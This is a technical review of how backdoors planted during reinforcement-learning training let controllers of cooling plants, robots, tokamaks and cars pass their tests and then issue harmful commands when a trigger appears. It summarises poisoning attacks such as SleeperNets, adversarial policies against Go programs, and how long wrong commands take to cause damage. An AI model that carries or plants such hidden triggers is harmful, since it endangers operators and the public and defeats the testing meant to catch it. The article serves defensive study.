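# How Compromised Reinforcement Learning Controllers Cause Harm in Physical Systems

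## Learned controllers and hidden triggers

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called an agent tries actions and learns to choose the ones that earn more reward. Engineers use RL to build controllers, which turn sensor readings into commands for a machine. Someone who tampers with the training can produce a controller that runs its machine well in ordinary use but acts harmfully when a chosen signal appears. In an experiment at Northeastern University, a small wheeled robot crossed an intersection safely, but when the signal was in view of its camera, the same software made it accelerate into another robot. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* that this was, to their knowledge, the first case of such hidden behaviour carrying over from a simulator to real robots. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reports related attacks on another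 small robot, the TurtleBot3.

The crash needed no fault in the camera or the motors. The harmful command came from the rule that the software had learned.

### The closed loop

An air-cooling unit in a data centre is a simple example for illustrating these ideas. The unit cools warm air with cold water and blows the air towards the servers. Its two adjustable parts are a fan, which sets the airflow, and a valve, which sets how much cold water comes in. Sensors measure the temperature in the cold aisle, the corridor from which the servers draw their air.

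The controller reads the sensors and sends a command to the fan and the valve. The command changes the air temperature, the sensors read the change, and the new reading shapes the next command. This closed loop corrects small mistakes by itself. If the fan runs a little too slowly, the aisle warms, the reading rises, and the controller speeds the fan up. But if the controller stops responding to the reading, the loop keeps running and the aisle keeps warming.

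Most cooling units use a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, a short formula that responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Staff tune it by hand, usually with a wide margin against overheating. Each unit controls only its own part of the room, so the eleven or so units in a room are not coordinated. RL can control them together.

### Learning a policy

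*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing the PID controllers in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China with reinforcement learning (RL). The system provides a concrete example of each RL term.

The state is what the agent observes at one moment. In the server rooms, it consisted of about 80 numbers, refreshed every two to five minutes: temperatures and humidity in the aisles, water and air temperatures at each cooling unit, and the power drawn by the servers. The action is the agent's command, which set a fan speed and a valve opening for each of the 11 cooling units, or 22 numbers in total. A transition is the step from one state to the next after an action. Here, the physics of air, water and heat determines that step.

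The reward is a number that scores each step. For a single unit with a single sensor, and leaving out a similar term for the temperature of the air that the unit blows out, the formula of Zhan and colleagues comes down to this:

r = c − β₁f³ − β₂ ln(1 + exp(θ − θmax)) − β₃o

Here f is the fan speed, o is the valve opening, θ is the cold-aisle temperature and θmax is its limit. The constant c keeps the reward positive, and the β's are weights that the designers choose. Fan speed is cubed because a fan's power consumption rises with the cube of its speed, so running it 10% faster uses about a third more power. The logarithm is the temperature penalty, which is close to zero when the room is cool and climbs steadily once it is hot. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.007 at five degrees below the limit and 5.007 at five degrees above.

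Slowing the fan earns reward at once, while the penalty for a warm aisle comes later. The agent therefore has to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards discounted. Each further step multiplies the reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, for example, a reward one hour ahead is weighted at 89% and a reward one day ahead at about 6%.

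Together these parts make up a Markov decision process, M = (S, A, R, T, γ). S is the set of possible states and A the set of possible actions. R gives the reward for taking an action in a state. T gives the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′. The word "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action and not on the earlier history. A policy, π, is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a set of probabilities over actions. The value of a policy in state s is the return it earns on average from there:

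Vπ(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s and follow π]

Training searches for the policy with the highest value. In many projects the agent practises in a simulator. Zhan and colleagues considered live experiments on working servers nearly impossible and an accurate simulator too hard to build. They used offline RL instead, training the policy on records of how the existing controllers had run the server rooms. Either way, the policy learns what the designers intend only from the reward formula and from the data or simulator that stands in for the real machine. An attacker who alters any of these can change the resulting policy without touching the training algorithm.

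### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is hidden behaviour, put into a controller during design or training, that stays inactive until a trigger appears. The trigger is an observation or event the attacker chooses, and the target action is the command the attacker wants the controller to issue in response. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) describes the attacker's two aims as attack success and attack stealth.

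Both can be written compactly. Here δ(s) is state s with the trigger added, a⁺ is the target action, π⁺ is the compromised policy, and π is the policy of a clean controller produced by the same training without tampering.

- Attack success: π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)), the probability of the target action when the trigger is present, should be as close to 1 as possible on average over the states.
- Attack stealth: |Vπ⁺(s) − Vπ(s)|, the gap in value between the compromised and the clean policy, should be as close to 0 as possible. Both values refer to the original task, in which no trigger occurs.

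In the server room, the target action might be to run every fan at minimum speed. A compromised policy would save energy and keep the aisles cool for months. When the trigger appeared, it would slow every fan to the minimum, however hot the room was.

Researchers measure the two aims by attack success rate and benign return. The attack success rate is the share of triggered cases in which the attacker's chosen outcome occurs. When a controller picks from a short list of commands, Rathbun and colleagues average the probability of the target action over triggered states. When commands are continuous, as fan speeds are, requiring an exact match would be too strict, so they count an action as a success if every part of it is within 0.2 of the target. Benign return is the reward that the compromised agent earns when no trigger is present. In Half Cheetah, a standard simulated running task, their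 attack had a success rate of 92.4%. The compromised agents earned a benign return of 1,628, compared with 1,736 for clean ones, a gap of about one standard deviation.

An attack can have a high success rate but still perform poorly on benign return. In the simulated version of the intersection task, an older attack succeeded 99.8% of the time but lowered the benign return from 238 to 159, a drop that Rathbun and colleagues judged would make the attack easy to detect.

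By this definition, the attack success rate counts commands rather than damage. A rate of 92% for "fans to minimum" would not show how warm the servers became or whether anyone noticed in time. Studies also count different outcomes, so their percentages cannot be compared without checking what each study measured.

### Failures that look similar

A false sensor reading can lead to the same dangerous command without a backdoor. If an intruder makes a cold aisle at 30°C appear to be at 18°C, a clean controller will slow the fans, which is the correct response to that reading. Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, ran a harmless test of this kind in simulation. Their policy controls a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. They added an offset to one measurement, without changing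 the plasma itself, to see whether the policy would adjust the machine until the false reading returned to its target. A sound policy should do this, so protection against false readings has to start with the sensors. A backdoor is a fault in the policy itself, so accurate sensors do not remove it. The two kinds of attack can overlap, since a backdoor's trigger also reaches the controller through its sensors, but the attacker prepares the backdoor during training.

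Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, describe an ordinary defect in a learned controller. In one discharge, their policy held the plasma steady while the electrical current in it was level. When the current began to ramp down, the plasma drifted and oscillated because the machine no longer behaved like the model used in training. Nobody chose that weakness, and it could have appeared under other conditions. With a backdoor, an attacker chooses both the condition and the command it triggers, and can pick a condition that normal operation never produces.

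A badly chosen reward is also different from a backdoor. If the designers of the cooling system had set the temperature weight β₂ too low, the agent would have learned to let the servers run hot, because the energy saved would outweigh the penalty. That would be a serious mistake, but anyone monitoring the temperature would notice it on any warm day. The agent would also be following its reward formula, whereas a backdoored policy follows the formula only until the trigger appears.

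### Where tampering can enter

Poisoning, the tampering itself, can happen wherever a developer relies on something that other people made or can reach. An attacker can poison a policy learned entirely from operating records, like the one in the Chinese server rooms, by altering those records. *SleeperNets* assumes an intruder on the training computer who can change both the rewards and the observations stored there. A developer who trains in a simulator has to trust whoever wrote it and, if training runs on rented machines, the cloud provider as well. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* describes an attacker who uses this route and can neither see nor change the rewards, so guarding the rewards would not be enough. A company that buys a finished model leaves all of the training to its supplier, and may have no clean controller to compare the model with.

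### What learned controllers command today

The harm a backdoor could do depends first on what the policy can command. The systems below are working or experimental controllers, and none of the accounts of them describes tampering.

Fusion experiments give learned policies very direct control for very short periods. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, describe a policy that replaced the standard plasma shape controller on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. It read the magnetic sensors and sent commands every 250 microseconds to the electronics that set the voltage on the 18 shaping coils. The team ran it at the end of experiments to avoid disturbing other research, and in one early test extended its period of control from half a second to three seconds. A separate, faster loop for the plasma's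 vertical position could stay on as a support. On EXL-50U, a Chinese machine, the policy of Xing and colleagues set the voltage of the coil that controls vertical position, but only during a fixed window of a fraction of a second, after which the normal control system resumed. The policy stayed stable within its window in more than ten discharges. In the seven that the team analysed closely, it was about as accurate as the PID controller, typically within a few millimetres, and used less voltage.

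Larger machines have not reached that stage. The policy of Choi and colleagues has run only in simulation, where it adjusts the current, heating power and shape of a plasma on the scale of ITER, the international fusion reactor. Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems plan to test whether DeepMind's software can help operate a new tokamak, SPARC, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025).

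In the Chinese data centre, the policy itself set fan speeds and valve openings for days or weeks at a time. As a precaution, the operator at first let Zhan and colleagues control only four of the eleven units in a room, then six, then all eleven. Over more than 2,000 hours, the policy improved cooling efficiency by 14% to 21% compared with the PID controllers, and the team observed no breach of the temperature limits.

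The clearest example from the chemical industry is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several RL agents there directly control acid gas removal, which uses a chemical solution to strip hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas. The supplier, Yokogawa (2025), trained the agents on a simulator of the plant, introduced them in three phases, and then connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. Yokogawa reports that the plant uses 10% to 15% less steam and solution and about 5% less power. These are early results from the vendor, and its announcement does not list the valves and pumps that the agents can control.

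In other installations the policy proposes a setpoint, a target value that a conventional controller then tries to reach. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a policy that chooses an airflow setpoint. Meta trained it in an offline simulator because training on the live system might have let the servers overheat. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, describes a similar arrangement in the cooling plants of two commercial buildings. Every five minutes an agent recommended temperatures and other targets, and which equipment to switch on or off. When it found no action that it predicted to be safe, the building's old rule-based system took over. The agent cut energy use by 9% at one site and 13% at the other. A backdoor could still make such an agent request a harmful target, but the request would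 have to pass through a conventional controller before any equipment moved.

After looking at a wide range of industries, Rawat concludes that companies usually give RL one narrow part of an established system. The buildings fit that description better than the Chinese server rooms, where the policy eventually ran every cooling unit. Rawat does not count Google's well-known data-centre cooling as confirmed RL without a public primary source showing that a learned policy was in control.

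An agent can also run without controlling any equipment. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes a "shadow mode" in which the agent reads live sensors and computes commands, but the system only records them for comparison with the existing controller's. In data centres, this arrangement is closer to the norm than full control. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes RL use in production-scale facilities as still at an early stage, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from real deployments lags behind the sophistication of the algorithms.

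## Why a compromised controller passes its tests

The learned policy's good record in the two Chinese server rooms is strong evidence that it can cool a server room. But a compromised policy could have produced the same record, so the record is not evidence that the policy is free of a backdoor.

Bayes' rule makes the point exact:

odds of a backdoor after a pass = odds before × P(pass | backdoor) / P(pass | clean)

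If compromised and clean controllers both pass a test 99% of the time, a pass doesn't change the probability that a controller is compromised. A test helps only if a backdoor makes the controller do worse on it. An attacker who keeps the controller's return close to that of a clean controller when the backdoor's trigger is absent also keeps their pass rates close.

### From TrojDRL to SleeperNets

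Researchers had already planted backdoors in image classifiers. In *TrojDRL* (2019), Kiourti, Wardega, Jha and Li planted them in reinforcement learning agents, which as far as they knew nobody had done before. They trained agents on six Atari video games and considered two kinds of attacker. The first runs a training service and can change everything that passes between the agent and the game. The second can only supply a tampered game, so the client is free to watch the training.

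Tampering with 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough to compromise an agent. In Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in play with a paddle, the team counted how many states passed before the agent lost a life. Without the trigger, agents compromised by the two kinds of attacker lasted 660 and 621 states on average, and a clean agent lasted 613. Results varied by several hundred states from run to run, so these differences mean little, and a buyer who tested the agents only on ordinary games would have had no reason to prefer the clean one. With the trigger constantly in view, the compromised agents lasted 24 and 26 states. The clean agent lasted 723, so the trigger did no harm by itself.

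Cui, Han and colleagues (2023), in *BadRL*, reduced the tampering to 0.003% of training steps by targeting the moments when a wrong action loses the agent the most reward. Their attacker needs more knowledge, however, and has to practise beforehand in a simulator of the untampered task. Cui and colleagues also argued that attacks on reinforcement learning should be measured by lost reward as well as attack success rate, because one wrong action may do no harm or may lead to a state from which the agent never recovers.

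Both attacks gave the agent a fixed bonus or penalty in triggered states. In the 2024 SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues used two small counterexamples to prove that no fixed amount works for every task. In one, the bonus for choosing the target action never outweighs what the agent can earn later by avoiding it, whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.5. A typical value in practice is 0.99. In the other, the bonuses make a slow route to the goal more rewarding than a fast one, so the agent gets worse at its ordinary task and the tampering becomes easier to notice. The SleeperNets attack instead adapts its changes to what the agent would otherwise have earned, which let Rathbun and colleagues prove that it works, at least in theory.

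### Why better training keeps the backdoor

The proof compares two training problems. M is the original task. M′ is the altered version on which the agent really trains, and it contains both the ordinary states s and their triggered versions δ(s). Let Vπ be the value of a policy π in M and V′π its value in M′. For every policy, two equalities hold:

V′π(δ(s)) = π(a⁺ | δ(s))

V′π(s) = Vπ(s)

The upper equality means that the value of a policy in a triggered state is the probability that it chooses the target action a⁺, so nothing that happens afterwards, such as a crash, affects that value. The lower equality means that the tampering leaves the value of every ordinary state unchanged.

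Two theorems follow for a policy π*:

- In triggered states, π* is optimal in M′ if and only if π*(a⁺ | δ(s)) = 1 for every s.
- In ordinary states, π* is optimal in M′ if and only if it is optimal in M.

Suppose a half-trained cooling policy has a 60% chance of slowing the fans when the trigger appears. Its value in that state is 0.6, and only a higher chance can raise it. Longer training or a better algorithm would bring the policy closer to the optimum of M′, where the chance is 100%, and would also make it better at cooling the room on ordinary days. A developer who doubts the controller and trains it further would therefore get a more efficient controller with a more reliable backdoor. Because the two goals do not compete, the benign return need not fall and reveal the attack.

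The theorems assume that triggered states never occur in the original task, because otherwise the attacker's rewards would conflict with the genuine ones. Rathbun and colleagues found that in practice these states only need to be rare during training. The theorems also assume that each triggered state corresponds to exactly one ordinary state. The proof uses the exact value of the agent's policy, which a real attacker can only estimate, and it describes an optimal policy, which a neural network only approximates.

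The result also holds only while the developer keeps training on the altered problem, and does not cover a policy that someone later retrains on clean data. Cui and colleagues treated this as a practical difficulty for the attacker, because an agent can forget a backdoor as it learns from clean data.

SleeperNets may also need rewards far larger or smaller than the task could produce. Many training programs clip rewards to a fixed range, and a simple check for impossible values would expose such rewards. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) repeated the earlier attacks with rewards held to their natural range. In Highway Merge, a simulated motorway task, the success rate fell to 1.5% for SleeperNets and 1.2% for TrojDRL. In CAGE-2, a simulation of network defence, neither reached 6%.

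The new attack, Q-Incept, keeps rewards within the natural range. Its success rate was 100% in five of seven environments, 93% in CAGE-2 and 62% in Highway Merge, where it tampered with a tenth of all training steps. A similar pair of optimality theorems applies to it. Limiting rewards therefore stops some attacks, but a controller can still perform well and be unsafe.

### What the success rate counts

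Rathbun and colleagues compared SleeperNets with the two earlier methods in six simulated environments: two Atari games, a racing game, Highway Merge, a robot navigation task called Safety Car, and bitcoin trading. SleeperNets had an average attack success rate of 100% in all six, and its benign return was at least 96.5% of a clean agent's. The table gives the results for Safety Car and for Highway Merge, where attack success differed most between the methods.

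| Attack | Highway Merge: attack success | Highway Merge: benign return | Safety Car: attack success | Safety Car: benign return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleeperNets | 100% | 99.0% | 100% | 96.5% |
| TrojDRL | 57.2% | 91.4% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| BadRL | 0.2% | 100% | 70.6% | 83.6% |

Benign return here is a share of a clean agent's return. BadRL gets a perfect score in Highway Merge only because it plants almost no backdoor there, which leaves the agent almost unchanged.

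The comparison somewhat favours SleeperNets. To give all three methods similar access, the team used a version of TrojDRL that cannot change the agent's actions and a version of BadRL without its optimised triggers. The figures are averages over three training runs, with each method at its best setting. The benign return in Safety Car had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, so the 96.5% is a rough figure.

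Like the earlier success rates, the 100% measures commands, not damage. The team added the trigger to observations from an episode that had already finished, so the agent's choices could not cause a crash. In Highway Merge, the target action was to merge right, which could easily cause a crash at the wrong moment but might do nothing at another. In the trading task, the team thought the agent could correct a bad trade the next day, losing only one day's price change.

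Some of the easiest targets may be easy because the action matters so little. Rathbun and colleagues suggested that Q-Incept poisoned Breakout easily because the player can often stand still for several steps without penalty, and that Safety Car was fairly simple because the car accelerates weakly. Games in which one wrong move can end the attempt were harder, at least for the earlier attacks. The researchers did not test these explanations separately. Still, the explanations are a reason not to read a high success rate as a measure of danger. The Breakout figures in *TrojDRL* come closer to measuring danger, since they count the steps until the agent loses something.

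### The arithmetic of testing

A tester might hope to come across the trigger by accident. Suppose it appears by chance in a fraction q of test episodes, and that the episodes are independent. The probability that all n episodes miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−qn)

If the probability q that the trigger appears in any one episode is one in a million, 100,000 test episodes have about a 90% chance of missing it, and a million episodes have a 37% chance. For a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, the tester would need about 3/q episodes, or three million. At five minutes each, 100,000 episodes would take one machine almost a year, and three million would take more than 28 years. A simulator is much faster, but it only produces the situations its designers put into it, and an attacker may have tampered with it.

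If a secret trigger never occurs naturally, q = 0 and the probability of missing it is 100% for any number of episodes. In the Safety Car experiment, the trigger was an observation that the simulated world cannot produce on its own, so no amount of ordinary testing in that environment could have revealed the backdoor.

Even when the trigger appears in a test, testers can miss it, because a robot that brakes or turns oddly once in a million runs seems to have a rare but ordinary fault. To find the cause, a tester would have to save the run, repeat it and connect the odd command to the detail of the scene that triggered it.

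If 100,000 independent episodes pass without a failure, the same formula lets a tester conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 3/n, or one in 33,000. This is useful for estimating the risk from wear, weather and unusual traffic, which arise by chance. But an attacker can choose when to present the trigger, and can do so on the first day of operation however rare it was in the tests.

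### Clean agents also fail under attack

A controller that performs well on average can still fail badly in the worst case, even when nobody has tampered with its training. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied simulated humanoid robots that had learned contact games by playing against copies of each other. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The researchers took a trained runner, stopped it from learning further, and trained a new blocker whose only reward came from beating it. The new blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up. It won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

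The runner was losing because of what it saw. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of its games against the same blocker. Hiding a normal blocker's position made the runner do worse. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behavior alone did not explain the losses. The attack relied on particular body positions that made the runner's policy issue bad commands. Finding them took less than 3% as much training as the runner had received.

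The result depends on the runner's policy staying fixed. Gleave and colleagues pointed out that this assumption is realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it. Freezing keeps the test results valid, but it also gives an attacker an unchanging policy to attack.

These runners may not have been very good, but KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far above human level, is also vulnerable to adversaries. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo itself. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

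Human amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. It beats KataGo by drawing it into forming a large ring of stones. KataGo misjudges the danger to the ring and lets the adversary capture it. Human experts learned this cyclic attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. KataGo had played an enormous number of training games against itself without learning to avoid the mistake.

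The weakness was hard to remove even after it was known. KataGo's developer began adding cyclic positions to the training in December 2022, and the new networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against these networks. One used a larger ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, with KataGo searching 65,536 positions per move. Another exploited an unrelated blunder, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games against a December 2023 network, though the attack weakened when KataGo searched more deeply.

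Tseng and colleagues also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final defender reliably beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but the last adversary won 42% of its games against it, even when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of its games when the defender searched fewer positions, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

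Changing the type of neural network did not solve the problem either. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches. The team replaced it with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but a retrained adversary won 78% of games. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a hybrid of the two designs against the original cyclic adversary. Tseng and colleagues describe such a hybrid as more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable.

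These win rates are for networks from 2024 and earlier. In July 2026, the KataGo project published its first official release with transformer models, which it describes as stronger than all its previous ones. The earlier results suggest that greater strength alone would not show that these models are safe from cyclic attacks. Across the experiments, defending against a known attack took little effort, unlike defending against the next one.

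### Controllers trained to be safe

The Go programs were trained only to win. In safe reinforcement learning, designers add a second score, a safety cost, and train the policy to earn reward while keeping that cost below a limit. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such controllers stay safe when an attacker slightly alters their observations. The controllers had not been tampered with, and the attacker could not look inside them but had 20 recordings of each one operating normally and safely, and a simulator of the same task.

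In the driving simulator MetaDrive, the average return fell from 256.5 without the attack to 246.7 under its strongest version, a difference that a test that measured only reward would hardly detect. The average safety cost, which counts time steps above a speed limit, rose from 0.01 to 11.93. This is a mild violation, since the car was speeding for about 12 steps in an episode of up to 1,001.

Other tasks went much worse. A simulated drone went from no violations to leaving its corridor or flying too fast in about 256 of 300 steps. As Fan and colleagues strengthened the attack, the drone's return went up, because the reward did not account for the danger.

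The team repeated the attack on a small real robot that drove around an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked segments and in none of 20 segments without an attack. Random changes of the same size caused no exits in five segments, so ordinary sensor noise would not have exposed the weakness. The experiment assumed that the attacker had already compromised the software that processes the robot's camera images, and did not test how hard that would be.

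In simulation, recordings of a different controller for the same task worked about as well as recordings of the controller under attack, so keeping one controller's data secret offers limited protection.

Attempts to harden the controllers had mixed results. The most effective method trained the policy to respond less sharply to small changes in its observations. In one car task, it reduced the safety cost under attack from 96.8 to 0.8. But methods of this type also lowered performance, and in the drone task the return without any attack fell from 1,137 to 553. Training the controllers on examples of attacks was less dependable, and it left the drone with more violations than the unprotected version.

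### What a backdoor adds

Clean controllers can fail this badly too, but a backdoor gives the attacker more control.

An attacker targeting a clean controller has to find a weakness and accept whatever behavior it causes. In a simulated sumo game, Gleave and colleagues found an opponent that won 88% of its matches against one trained wrestler but only 62% and 45% against two others. An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the command before training starts. Training then strengthens the link between trigger and command, and in the SleeperNets experiments the triggered agents chose the target action every time.

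A backdoor can also stay inactive for months and then needs only its trigger. In contrast, the robot attack of Fan and colleagues has to calculate a new change to the observations at every control step, and a Go adversary has to play a whole game in a particular way. One brief appearance of the trigger may not be enough to cause damage, however. The Breakout agents in *TrojDRL* lost a life only after about two dozen triggered states in a row. Rathbun and colleagues mention earlier work on policies with memory, in which the harmful behaviour continues after the trigger disappears.

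Searching for weaknesses also works less well against a backdoor. The adversaries in the robot games and in Go learned from feedback, because a slightly better attack won slightly more often. A compromised controller may behave normally until the complete trigger is present, in which case the search gets no feedback from a partial trigger. Detection methods therefore usually look for other signs of tampering.

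To get this control, the attacker needs access to the training. TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept all require someone to alter the data, the rewards or the environment while the agent is still learning, whereas beating KataGo only required being able to run a copy of it. A buyer cannot tell from test results whether anyone tampered with the training, so the buyer also needs to know who trained the controller, on what data and on whose computers.

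## How a wrong command becomes physical damage

A harmful command causes damage only after an actuator, such as a motor, valve or brake, carries it out. The machine usually has to keep moving the wrong way before it reaches a dangerous limit, which can take from about a second to several hours, depending on the machine.

### One command in the closed loop

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance behind the car ahead. Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, describe how OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, does this. In each control cycle, which lasts about 10 milliseconds in their simulations, the software estimates the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, then chooses an action such as accelerating or slowing down. A lower-level controller turns that action into throttle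 and brake commands for the actuators, and the next cycle starts from the new speed and distance.

Suppose a policy with a backdoor controls a car that is 15 m behind another at the same speed when the trigger appears. The policy commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². In one 10-millisecond cycle, this adds 0.02 m/s to the car's speed, which nobody on board would notice. A correct next command would remove the error. But the policy repeats the wrong command for as long as the trigger is present, even though the sensors correctly show the gap shrinking. After about 390 such commands in a row, the car hits the one in front.

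For this reason, Zhou and colleagues define a series of control actions as unsafe if carrying it out in a given series of states eventually brings the system into a hazardous state. On an empty road, the same 390 commands would only make the car go too fast.

A missing command can be as dangerous as a wrong one, so a target action could be as simple as "do not brake". *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists several ways control can be unsafe under System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in a design. A controller may fail to give a needed command, or give one that causes a hazard. It may also give the right command too early, too late or out of order, or stop giving it too soon.

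### Command, unsafe state and harm

Studies of attacks often treat three events as one: the controller takes the target action, the system reaches an unsafe state, and someone or something is harmed. Each can happen without the next.

Safety engineers distinguish hazards from losses. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as losing something people value, such as a life, a vehicle or a power supply. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions in the system's surroundings. For example, if a chemical plant releases toxic material and the wind carries it away from people, the hazard has occurred without causing injuries. The plant's designers cannot control the wind, but they can do something about the release.

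If harm comes only through the unsafe state, its probability once the trigger appears is

P(harm) = P(target action) × P(unsafe state | target action) × P(harm | unsafe state)

If the three probabilities were, for example, 100%, 40% and 10%, they would multiply to a 4% chance of harm. A study that counted only wrong commands, as the SleeperNets experiments did, would report an attack success rate of 100%.

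Zhou and colleagues altered OpenPilot's commands on the way to the actuators, without tampering with training, and caused a hazard in 83.4% of cases. This figure is not a crash rate, because their hazards include leaving the lane and stopping with no vehicle ahead, either of which may end without a collision.

A study's results also depend on how it defines an unsafe state. Zhou and colleagues treat a car as too close to the one ahead if it would cover the gap in less than two to three seconds at its current speed. A car travelling 15 m behind another at 72 km/h would cover the gap in 0.75 seconds, so by that standard it is already too close before the trigger appears. In the calculations below, the unsafe state is contact between the cars.

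### A direct push past a limit

A wrong command causes damage most simply by moving the machine steadily towards a limit. The time to unsafe state is how long harmful commands must continue before the machine reaches that limit.

For the two cars, assume that the one in front keeps a constant speed and that the one behind responds at once. With a gap d and an acceleration a, the time to contact is

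t = √(2d/a) = √(2 × 15 / 2) ≈ 3.9 seconds

The closing speed at contact is about 7.7 m/s, or 28 km/h. Doubling the gap to 30 m would make the crash easier to prevent by increasing the time before contact to 5.5 seconds. If nobody intervened, however, the crash would be more violent, because the closing speed would rise to 11 m/s.

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a check in OpenPilot's hardware interface that blocks acceleration above 2 m/s² and braking harder than 3.5 m/s². The command in the example would pass this check. Limiting acceleration gives people and other systems more time to act, but it does not stop the car from reaching the one in front.

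The time available for preventing the crash is shorter than 3.9 seconds, because the car also needs room to slow down. Suppose the trigger disappears and the policy starts braking at b = 3.5 m/s², the hardest braking that the check allows. It can avoid contact only if it starts within

t = √(2d/a) / √(1 + a/b) ≈ 3.1 seconds

For the last 0.8 seconds, the car is undamaged, but the policy can no longer prevent the crash.

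A driver can brake harder than the policy but needs time to react. Zhou et al. and Chen et al. both use an average reaction time of 2.5 seconds. If the driver recognises the problem as soon as the acceleration begins and brakes 2.5 seconds later, 8.75 m of the gap remains, the closing speed is 5 m/s, and braking at 1.4 m/s² is enough to avoid contact. If the driver starts braking one second later still, 2.75 m remains and the closing speed is 7 m/s. Avoiding contact then takes almost 9 m/s², about as much as an ordinary car can manage on a dry road.

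Zhou and colleagues describe the same race against time in general terms. An intervention succeeds fully only if

detection time + reaction time + correction time < time to unsafe state

A cold store allows far more time. Suppose that it is at 3°C, that its contents must stay below 8°C, and that the air outside is at 25°C. Its thermal time constant is 10 hours, which means that without cooling, the temperature difference from the outside air shrinks to 37% of its starting value in 10 hours. If a compromised controller switches off the cooling, the temperature after t hours is

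T(t) = 25 − 22e^(−t/10)

It reaches 8°C after about 2.6 hours (t = 10 ln(22/17)), roughly 2,400 times as long as the two cars take to collide. Some goods also tolerate a short time above the limit, which delays the harm further.

That time helps only if someone notices the problem. A car with driver assistance has a driver in it, but a cold store may be unattended all night. An attacker may also hide the problem from the people on duty. *Model-Based Risk Assessment for Cyber Physical Systems Security* (2020) considers an attack on a chemical reactor in which false data sent to the operator's display delays detection. By the time the operator acts, the hazard may have developed, and the correction may not reduce the damage.

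*Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calculates how long an attacker could fully control each of two systems before its controller had to begin restarting. The time was at most 1.23 seconds for a small laboratory helicopter and up to 6,235 seconds, or about an hour and three quarters, for a simulated warehouse that had to stay between 20°C and 30°C. These times are somewhat shorter than the time to unsafe state, because the calculation leaves time for the restart and requires that a trustworthy controller can still recover the system afterwards.

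Both figures are maxima. The helicopter has less time if it is already descending, and the warehouse has less if the weather outside is very hot or very cold. An attacker who can choose when to present the trigger can pick a moment when little time remains.

Water tanks lie between these extremes. In the worst cases given in *Evaluating Cascading Impact of Attacks on Resilience of Industrial Control Systems* (2019), an operator would have 448 to 2,523 seconds (about 7 to 42 minutes) before a tank overflowed or ran too low, depending on the tank and its starting level.

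### Amplification

A controller can also cause damage by making a small disturbance grow. This can happen through resonance, in which small pushes with the right rhythm build up into large movements, as they do on a child's swing.

The standard model is a second-order system:

x″ + 2ζωₙx′ + ωₙ²x = ωₙ²u

Here u is the input, x is the response, and each prime marks a rate of change. The natural frequency ωₙ is the frequency at which the system would swing without damping. The damping ratio ζ describes how quickly a swing dies out. If the input oscillates at β times the natural frequency, the response oscillates too, and the gain is the size of its oscillation divided by the size of the input's:

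gain = 1 / √((1 − β²)² + (2ζβ)²)

LibreTexts' *Frequency Response of Damped Second Order Systems* derives the largest value. For damping ratios below about 0.71, the gain peaks when β² = 1 − 2ζ², and

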